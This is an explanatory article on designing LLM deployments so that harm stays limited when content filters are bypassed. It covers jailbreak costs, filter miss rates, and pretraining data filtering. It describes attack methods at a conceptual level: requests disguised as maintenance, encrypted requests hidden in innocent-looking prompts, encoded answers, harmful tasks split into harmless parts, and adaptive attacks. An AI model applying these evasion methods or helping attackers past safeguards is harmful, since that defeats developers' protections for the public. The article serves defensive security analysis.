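# Limiting the harm when an LLM's content filter is bypassed

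## Content filters and what is left when one is bypassed

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually add content filters, which are separate classifiers that check users' requests or the model's answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Developers worry most about models helping with weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. All classifiers make mistakes. A filter's false positives are harmless requests that it blocks or downgrades, and its misses are dangerous requests that get through, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a user designed them to. A bypass, or jailbreak, is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many bypasses unlock one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

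Developers themselves do not expect filters to catch everything. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its general-access model Claude Fable 5, called it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Someone designing a deployment therefore has two quantities to work on:

expected harm from a dangerous request = (probability that the filter misses it) × (expected harm once it is through)

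The second factor is the harm done once the filter is bypassed. It deserves separate attention because attackers have some control over the first. A filter may miss very few dangerous requests on average, but a user who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it, and the filter will miss nearly all of that user's dangerous requests until the developer repairs it.

The harm from a bypass depends heavily on capability gain, also called uplift, which is how far a model takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration.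 By Anthropic's account, then, the bypass worked but provided almost no capability gain. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but comparing the bypassed model with weaker ones is the right way to test for capability gain.

### One request through a deployment

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for working code to attack someone else's server software, and words the request to look like routine maintenance. The assistant can run programs and reach the internet. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that deployed systems typically filter both the model's input and its output, although earlier evaluations of jailbreaks looked at the model alone.

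The input filter checks the request first. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to build one. A developer can prompt an ordinary language model to act as a classifier, which is quick to set up but expensive to run on every message. It can train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to develop but costs less per request. It can also use a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and adds almost no delay. The developer must also decide how suspicious a request has to look before the filter blocks it. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set that threshold low, accepting many false positives, so that only requests that looked clearly safe would pass. Our disguised request looks clearly safe, so it passes.

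A request that gets past the filter reaches the main model, which has undergone refusal training to teach it to decline harmful requests. The model may still recognise the request as harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its Astra model, reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use inputs built to get past safeguards, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a designer needs to know the refusal rate among requests that have already got past the filter, which could be a good deal lower. For example, suppose the filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the model refuses 95 of every 100. If the two fail independently, 5 dangerous requests in 10,000 get past both, but this rises to 50 if the disguises that work on the filter also defeat refusal half the time.

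If the model complies, an output filter checks the answer. This filter has a somewhat better chance of catching the attack than the input filter, because an answer that is useful to an attacker has to contain the attack code in some form, even if the wording of the request hid its purpose. Frontier Model Forum notes that a trained classifier can check an answer while the model is still producing it and cut it off partway. But the output filter is also a classifier, often trained by the same team on similar examples, so it can miss the same attacks as the input filter.

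So far the harm consists of text. An assistant with tools could also run the code, and what the code could then do depends on the permissions the operator gave the assistant. A sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, can keep the code from reaching its target. The operator can also require human approval before the assistant executes anything, or limit how long it works unattended. The Frontier Model Forum observes that such controls limit the model's ability to cause harm "even if other safeguards fail". They don't affect code that the user copies and runs elsewhere.

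The last safeguard is to log exchanges so that the developer can later find the bypass, suspend the account and retrain the filter. This shortens the time for which the technique works, although it cannot take back an answer that the user already has. Both Anthropic and OpenAI list analysis after the fact among their defences. Such analysis requires keeping data, which reduces privacy somewhat. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic retains business customer data for 30 days for Fable 5, for its restricted sibling Mythos 5 and for future models of equal or greater capability.

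### Capability and propensity

The model could write the attack code because refusal training had left that skill largely intact. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. A model has the capability to do a task if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are what it is inclined to do. For example, a model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so.

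*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability from propensity more sharply, by what each varies with. Capability is measured by how success changes as a task gets harder, and propensity by how behaviour changes with incentives, in which the paper includes the user's apparent intentions and signs of monitoring. This explains rather well what a bypass does. Disguising a request for attack code changes the features of the situation that govern whether the model attempts the task, but it does not make the code easier to write or change the model's skill.

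Refusal training works on those same features. Developers show the model examples of requests and suitable refusals, or reward it for the answers that human or AI raters prefer, and so adjust when it helps and when it declines. The Frontier Model Forum states that current methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". One piece of evidence is that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes reverse refusal training. So few examples could hardly teach a model a difficult subject from scratch, so more plausibly the model already had the knowledge and the extra training removed its tendency to refuse. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the same conclusion from jailbreaks of the older GPT-3.5, which the post treats as having a propensity to refuse content it could still produce.

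A bypass might still damage the model's performance, since an elaborate disguise could distract the model from the task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Benchmark performance fell by an average of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. It fell more on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks. The loss is smaller in the models whose capabilities matter most, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on it when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

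*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that a model's propensity to misuse them was largely unrelated to its capability, and that more capable models were not necessarily safer under pressure. Consistent refusals are also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Voudouris and colleagues note that a system may be able to produce a harmful chemical synthesis route but never reveal this in any test that is safe to run. They suggest estimating such abilities from harmless tasks with a similar structure.

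Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. An attacker who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards broadly enough would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

### Graceful degradation in two senses

LLM safety that relies on a content filter seems to lack what engineers of fault-tolerant systems have long called graceful degradation. A system degrades gracefully if it loses only some of its function when one part fails, whereas a brittle system performs well up to some limit and then collapses. In a safety design that degrades gracefully, the failure of one safeguard causes a limited loss of safety instead of a total one.

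*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight computer security design principles for systems that nobody knows how to build without flaws. Two of them apply directly to filters. Fail-safe defaults means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error.

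Their paper mentions an airline booking system that can illustrate both. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list, but only for the flights in that agent's charge. If an intruder steals a reservation agent's password, the login check has failed completely, but the intruder can still tamper only with the bookings of people whose names they already know. The intruder can't print passenger lists or use any function that the administrators never considered, because nobody granted the reservation agent access to them. If the system gave every logged-in user full access, the same password would let the intruder into everything.

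Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why the default matters so much. When a mechanism that grants permission has a mistake, it tends to shut out someone with a right to enter, who complains, so the operators soon learn of it. A mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed. A content filter is the second kind of mechanism. It passes whatever it does not recognise as dangerous, and its worst errors draw no complaints. Anthropic's wide margin for Fable 5 moves the filter some way towards the safer default but produces more false positives. A general-purpose assistant cannot fully adopt that default, because no one could list in advance every request it ought to answer. An operator can, however, list the files, programs and network addresses that the assistant may use.

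In discussions of language models, "graceful degradation" has come to mean two different things. One is keeping the service running when a filter flags a request. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, for example, the system can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, as *Behold Mythos!* describes. Opus 4.8 serves as a fallback model, a less capable model that answers in place of the main one, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The other meaning is limiting the harm when a filter fails to flag a harmful request. Our disguised request for attack code never goes to the fallback model because nothing flagged it, so the strongest model in the deployment answers it.

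A fallback model can still improve safety indirectly. It makes false positives less disruptive for users, so the developer can use a stricter filter, which is less likely to miss harmful content. But it does not limit the harm once the filter is bypassed, and limiting that harm is the aim of graceful degradation in the containment sense.

### Which limits survive a wrong verdict

Some measures only appear to contain harm. Developers can test a measure by assuming that the filter has wrongly labelled a request safe and checking whether the measure still works.

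Always-on limits remain in place when a content filter is bypassed, because they apply to every request regardless of what any detector flags. A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, or use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. Fixed tool permissions are another always-on limit. However, a user can supply missing knowledge in the prompt, and further training can restore what unlearning removed. Tamper resistance measures how much further training that takes. Always-on limits also apply to every user, so they restrict a vaccine researcher as much as a poisoner. This is a serious drawback wherever knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.

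Limits based on who the user is also hold when a filter is bypassed, provided that the developer determines the user's status without relying on that filter. For example, Mythos 5 is available only to selected organisations, so fooling Fable 5's filter does not give an outsider access to it. The risk is instead that an attacker passes the vetting or uses a stolen account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it assesses as higher risk. This assessment still works after a filter's mistake if it relies on identity checks. But if it relies on earlier flags from the same filter, an attacker whose requests have never been flagged avoids the stricter refusals.

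Detector-triggered limits apply only after a filter or monitor has flagged something, so they do nothing when the detector that triggers them is the one that missed the request. A second detector can still catch the misuse, and is more likely to if it examines different evidence. For Astra, OpenAI runs monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. Code that starts probing a stranger's server looks suspicious even if the original request seemed innocent. However, OpenAI built these monitors mainly to catch a model that exceeds its instructions, so it is less certain how well they work when the model is faithfully following a malicious user's instructions.

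| Measure | Class | Effect if the filter has wrongly passed the request |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Always-on | Still works, unless the user supplies the knowledge |
| Unlearning | Always-on | Still works, as far as the removal holds |
| Fixed tool permissions and sandbox | Always-on | Still limit actions, but not text |
| Strongest model reserved for vetted users | Set by user | Still works, if the vetting is sound |
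| Stricter refusals for risky accounts | Set by user | Depends on how the developer rates accounts |
| Fallback model for flagged requests | Detector-triggered | None |
| Output filter or action monitor | Detector-triggered | May work, if it does not share the first filter's error |

Refusal training doesn't fit neatly into any of the classes. It resembles an always-on limit because it is present on every request and needs no external flag. But it takes effect only when the model recognises a request as harmful, so in practice it works like another detector inside the main model, vulnerable to the same disguised requests. A cautious designer will count it as a detector. Logging is similarly mixed, because the system records every exchange but nobody acts on the record until a person or a program notices something wrong in it.

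## Deciding how much to rely on the filter

Two theoretical papers argue that developers can't build a perfect content filter, at least when the filter works from outside the model. If developers could, they would have little need for always-on limits. Tests of deployed models, however, show that some safeguards are very hard to bypass. These tests measure how common misses are and how much an attacker has to spend to find one, so their results are compatible with the papers' claim that some misses must remain.

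### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. They argue that a filter must use much less computing time than the model it protects, because a developer who could run an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. An attacker can therefore try to hide a request so that uncovering it takes more computing time than the filter has but less than the model has.

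The proof does this with a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open after a set amount of computation. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a number n, picks a random number r, and computes a key:

key = r^(2^t) mod n

Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square r repeatedly, t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The sender knows p and q and can use them to replace the enormous exponent with a much smaller one. The sender can therefore lock the message quickly, and chooses t to set how long others need to open it.

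An encrypted message on its own looks like gibberish, so a filter could block it. Ball and colleagues avoid this by hiding the message in prompts that look innocent. A program that writes innocent prompts makes a long series of random choices between possible next words, and the attacker uses the encrypted request in place of those random choices. The output of good encryption is indistinguishable from randomness, so the resulting prompts read like innocent ones and are about as varied. The target model recovers the encrypted request from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. A filter that accepts nearly all innocent prompts will accept nearly all of these.

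The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that there are a great many possible innocent prompts. It also assumes that the filter may query the model during training but has no access to the model's weights or internal workings in use. The theorem's most important limitation is that it proves only that a vulnerable model exists. The model in the proof has a built-in procedure for decoding these particular messages, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived. The theorem therefore does not estimate how often a filter would fail to protect an ordinary commercial model.

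They reply that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had considered a theoretical edge case until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter is perfect, but it is little help in estimating miss rates.

The theorem also doesn't cover some filters that developers already use. A linear probe reads the main model's activations, so it benefits from the model's computation. If the model has to decrypt a request to follow it, a probe might detect the request once the model has done that heavy computation. An output filter might too, because it reads the answer.

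Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies when it is very hard to work out whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Plainly written attack code is probably closer to this easy case, at least for a filter trained on similar code.

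Two further theorems cover prompt filters with much more computing time, but they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Another theorem extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. For someone deploying a model from a reputable developer, a model that cooperates with attackers is much less likely to be a problem than ordinary jailbreaks.

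### Encoded answers and divided tasks

An attacker can also have the model encode an answer that the filter would otherwise recognise. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this to derive an impossibility result for filters that judge outputs by their meaning. The result assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can decode it.

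To prove this, suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Some reversible code then turns forbidden texts into permitted ones, so any permitted output might be a forbidden text in a code that the user can decode and the filter can't. By the second assumption, the filter should forbid that output, which contradicts its being permitted. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to forbid everything.

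This result rules out only a filter that can guarantee, from the output alone, that a text has no harmful hidden meaning. A real filter works with probabilities, and a poem about the sea is very unlikely to be an encoded weapon design. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the encoding instructions there. The first assumption was also doubtful for the models of 2023, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge often made mistakes in arithmetic. They add that a model with a code interpreter could satisfy the assumption, which makes it more realistic for today's assistants with tools.

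Glukhov and colleagues also draw on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can take any program and decide whether its behaviour falls in a permitted set. A filter that has to decide whether code is malicious faces a version of this problem. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. They cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

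The strongest practical argument against relying on the filter is that a user can split a harmful task into harmless parts, ask for them in separate conversations and assemble the results. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its functions also appear in legitimate software. A filter that judged every exchange correctly would still let the parts through, and its measured miss rate would be zero.

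The attacker does have to know, or be able to learn, how the parts fit together. Someone who can already design the whole gains less from help with the pieces, but the gain can still be large if writing the pieces was the hard part. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which can cover several exchanges at once.

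Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether the miss rate has a lower limit in practice. They placed several types of filter around current models and gave the filters increasingly large query budgets. The rate of harmful outputs fell at first and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence, because the filters relied largely on keywords and simple rules, and keywords also determined which outputs counted as harmful. The limit may be specific to those filters and that scoring method.

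### How filters perform in a full pipeline

Xin and colleagues tested how much filters help when they check both a model's input and its output. They gathered 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven models, with six filters. They counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the input filter, the answer passed the output filter and a judge model classified the answer as meeting the harmful goal.

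Most of the attacks did badly against a good filter. On the small open model Mistral-7B, several methods succeeded more than 90% of the time without a filter. With OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filter, at most 5% of the samples from any method went undetected at both stages. With LlamaGuard, a dedicated classifier, the figure ranged from 0 to 26% depending on the method. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

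Some of the low figures are misleading. PromptGuard let almost nothing through, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so it was useless for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. On prompts without a jailbreak, LlamaGuard caught 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. o3 caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%, and it took over 250 times as long per sample.

These false positive rates matter because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 100 of them are dangerous. At LlamaGuard's rates, the filter would catch 96 of the 100 and block about 60,000 harmless requests. At o3's rates, it would catch 99 and block about 140,000. The study's harmless prompts, such as a request for a history of bomb technology, were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones, so a filter would block a smaller share of harmless requests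 in everyday traffic. But the people who ask questions like those in the study include historians, doctors and security staff, and a stricter filter restricts them most.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier despite this drawback, because the alternative was to delay the model until its safeguards had improved considerably.

Xin and colleagues' main experiments used attacks that were not adapted to the filter. In a smaller experiment, they changed one automated attack so that it kept revising its prompt until the output also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds per attempt rose from 2.03 to 3.42.

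The paper interprets this as evidence that filters make an attack harder even when the attacker plans for them. That is true, but the added difficulty was small, because an attacker who could test prompts against the filter regained most of the success lost to it. The experiment covered one attack, one small model and one of the less sensitive filters, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a frontier deployment. It does show that a miss rate measured on old attacks can be far too low for an attacker who adapts.

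### The price of a universal jailbreak

The best public comparison of frontier models is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI safeguards. The team tried to find universal jailbreaks for four flagship models and estimated what each one would cost an attacker. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks, from which the team drew 1,000 at random. An experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

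The team tested attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both stages were run on all 72 requests, and any that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

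| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimated lower bound) |

Each of the first two costs is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would have to spend, not the amount the testers spent before giving up. It uses the rule of three: if none of n random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all candidates work. For 1,000 candidates that means fewer than about 3 in 1,000, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least several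 hundred before finding one that works.

The bound therefore applies only to that pool and that way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, although they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Xin and colleagues' adaptive experiment suggests that this omission could matter a great deal. The costs also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, stresses that finding no jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety".

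The team also did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Their automated scoring missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, which suggests that the counts for Grok and Gemini are too low. Undercounting is less of a worry for the stronger safeguards, because reviewers found no successful jailbreaks when they read 200 responses from two earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

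The results by domain provide some evidence that the filters make jailbreaking harder. Timm and colleagues also sent each request without any jailbreak and recorded how often the provider's system rejected it before the model produced anything. Gemini's system rejected nearly all of the biological requests and almost none of the others. Grok's rejected over 80% of the biological requests, 39% of the chemical ones and few or none of the rest. The random search found universal jailbreaks for both models in every domain except biology, where their providers' systems had rejected the most requests.

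This is only a correlation over a few domains, and a system can get a strong result without blocking requests before the model answers. Fable 5's system rejected every plain request in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected hardly any plain chemical requests, yet no universal jailbreak worked there either. Its resistance in chemistry presumably came from refusal training or from checks during and after the answer. Two deployments with the same score can therefore depend on their input filters to very different degrees, and a designer would need to know which safeguard stopped the attacks before weakening or replacing any of them.

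Anthropic reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak for cyber capabilities. But the company says every safeguard in use in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks. The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June was one of these. If some jailbreaks will always remain, the realistic aim for a filter is to make them slow and difficult to find.

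Later testing by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, suggests that sustained pressure still weakens safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports this finding in its description of Gray Swan's tracker, which covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The article gives no figures for it, so it is hard to know how large the effect is. The article does give widely varying percentages for manipulation, but these concern malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, not users bypassing a content filter.

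### Attempts, misses and harm

The earlier formula for expected harm covered a single request, but attackers can try again. Over many attempts it becomes

expected harm = attempts × miss rate × harm given bypass

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, the filter misses 0.1% of them, and each success does 100 units of harm (the harm given bypass). On average one attempt succeeds, so the expected harm is 100 units. Lowering the miss rate to 0.01% would reduce the expected harm to 10 units, and so would lowering the harm given bypass to 10 units.

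The two improvements look equivalent, but they may not be once attackers respond. If every attempt has the same independent chance m of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)^n

If a filter misses 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the miss rate to 0.01% reduces that chance to 9.5%, but making 10,000 attempts raises it back to 63%. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold improvement in the filter by making ten times as many attempts, which may be easy if the attempts are automated.

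Whether retrying also undoes a reduction in harm depends on the kind of harm. Some attackers need only one answer, such as the method for a particular step in making a weapon, and gain nothing from getting it again. The expected harm from such an attacker is the chance of at least one success multiplied by the harm given bypass, so it can't exceed the harm given bypass however many times they retry.

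| Design | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate 0.1%, harm 100 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| Miss rate 0.01%, harm 100 | 9.5 | 63 | 100 |
| Miss rate 0.1%, harm 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |

With enough attempts, an attacker gets the same result against the better filter as against the worse one. Retrying does not raise the harm of each success, so the harm stays at 10 under the design that limits it.

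Other harms add up with each successful bypass. If every success produces another convincing fraud message and another victim, 10,000 attempts do ten times the harm of 1,000 under any of these designs. The better filter and the harm limit are then equally good, so the choice depends on which costs less and inconveniences legitimate users less. The filter may well be the better choice, because it affects only the requests it flags, whereas an always-on limit affects everyone.

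Developers can also limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts. Suppose each blocked request carries a 1% chance of suspension. At a miss rate of 0.1%, an attacker has only about a 9% chance of getting something through before losing the account, and would need about 11 accounts on average to succeed once. At 0.01%, they would need about 100. Suspension therefore preserves much of the value of a better filter, but it helps much less if anyone with an email address can open a new account.

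The same reasoning gives a rough price for a bypass. If each attempt costs 10 cents, the average cost of the first success is $100 at a miss rate of 0.1% and $1,000 at 0.01%. Either amount might deter someone acting on a whim, but wouldn't deter a government or a criminal group that expected to earn much more from the attack. The cost of a bypass has to be compared with what the attackers in question would pay and what similar help would cost elsewhere. FAR.AI points out in its announcement that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If a model of similar ability is cheap to jailbreak, a stronger filter mostly moves the attack to that model. A stronger filter matters more when attackers couldn't easily find the same abilities in another model or elsewhere.

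### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is not true of real attempts. Repeating the same request rarely works. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 plain requests ten times to every model. At least one try succeeded for 15 of the requests on Grok 4.5, for one each on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for none on Fable 5. The calculation should therefore count only new disguises as attempts, though even these are often variations on an old one and so not fully independent.

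Timm and colleagues correct for this kind of overlap when they estimate costs. They measure how many building blocks each pair of working jailbreaks shares and work out how many distinct jailbreaks the collection is really worth. With ten equally effective jailbreaks, the formula reduces to

effective number = 100 / (10 + sum of the overlaps over all ordered pairs)

Ten jailbreaks form 90 ordered pairs. The effective number of jailbreaks is 10 if no two share anything and 1 if all ten are identical. If each pair shares half of its building blocks, the effective number is 100/55, or about 1.8. A model with ten closely related weaknesses is harder to break than one with ten separate weaknesses, because an attacker searching at random has fewer distinct targets. It is probably also easier to repair, since one fix may deal with several weaknesses.

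Attempts to get past the filter are furthest from independent when an attacker has a universal jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 1,000 attempts against a filter with an average miss rate of 0.1%, so 1,000 of the million attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, about 632 of the attackers get something through, and most of those get only one or two answers. If instead one attacker has a universal jailbreak that always works and the other 999 get nothing, the average miss rate is the same, but one person has all 1,000 dangerous answers.

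This is much worse if a serious attack needs many answers. Suppose a project requires help with 50 steps. If the filter misses 0.1% of attempts, independently of each other, each step takes 1,000 attempts on average, so the project takes about 50,000. With a technique that works 75% of the time, the threshold in FAR.AI's tests, the project takes about 67 attempts. The attacker also has far fewer requests blocked, so the developer has fewer chances to notice and suspend the account.

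The independence assumption thus overstates the chance that a given attacker gets anything through the filter, and understates how much a successful attacker gets. The second error grows if the attacker publishes the technique, because everyone else can then use it. The original search might have cost thousands of dollars, but the next user pays almost nothing. The difference between narrow and universal techniques is one reason Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

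A designer should therefore ask a filter's developer for measurements of its average miss rate on realistic traffic and of the effort an adaptive attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. The miss rate is the better guide when the likely attackers are numerous and casual and each success does little harm. In such cases it is reasonable to rely mainly on a good filter and to spend further effort on reducing its false positives. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak matters more when a few patient attackers could do great damage with a complete set of answers. Even a very good filter mainly delays such attackers, so the designer has to decide how much harm would be tolerable when one gets past it.

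## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from that collection before training begins. If it works, the protection is always in place, so an attacker who gets past every other safeguard reaches a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to help.

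Filtering training data has worked best on specialised scientific facts and less well on skills such as hacking. It does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or a search engine gives it after training.

### How a developer filters the data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of the procedure. The team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

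The developer first has to choose what to exclude. "Bioweapons" is too vague for a program to act on, and a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous. The team therefore used a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. For example, one question is which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The test comes with 24,453 related documents, which the team used as examples of the text to remove.

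Next, the team had a language model extract key terms from the example documents, and a simple program searched the whole training set for them. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in. This decided the outcome for about 92% of the documents with very little computation.

Keywords can't distinguish a paper on making a virus more infectious from a leaflet about hand washing, so the developer can send the remaining documents to a better classifier. The team trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, including ordinary biology texts so that it would learn to tell them from dangerous ones. Running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the language model.

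The team compared two filters. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two key terms, which came to 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak filter did the same to the main set but used the classifier on the final set and removed 4.96% of it, so the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that keywords alone would have removed. To keep the amount of science in the final set roughly constant, the team replaced the removed documents with others that contained key terms but had passed the classifier.

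The developer then trains a new model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text for comparison.

Finally, the developer tests the model on both the excluded knowledge and closely related knowledge. Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures how probable the model finds each one. They tested related knowledge with school and college biology questions, and other abilities with benchmarks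 of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense.

### How well the knowledge stayed out

The filtered models scored at about chance when they couldn't compare the options. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they did much worse than the unfiltered model, though still better than guessing. The team found no overall loss on subjects outside biology.

The team tried to bring the knowledge back to check whether it was missing or only hidden. They ran the same attacks on models protected by circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

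| Attack | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | Still well below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps | Knowledge returned far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | No change | Protection soon lost |
| 16 example questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | More protection |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | No protection | Substantial protection |
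| Fine-tuning plus a passage containing the answer | No protection | No protection |

The filtered models relearned some of the excluded material when they were attacked with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on 305 million tokens. But safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The results of fine-tuning on unrelated text are perhaps more telling. Ordinary encyclopedia articles can't teach a model about biological threats, so any such knowledge that returns after training on them must have been in the model already. It returned in the models with circuit breaking but not in the filtered ones.

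O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not large in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They suggest that getting good training text may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. However, part of that money paid for test questions an attacker wouldn't need, so the obstacle could be much smaller.

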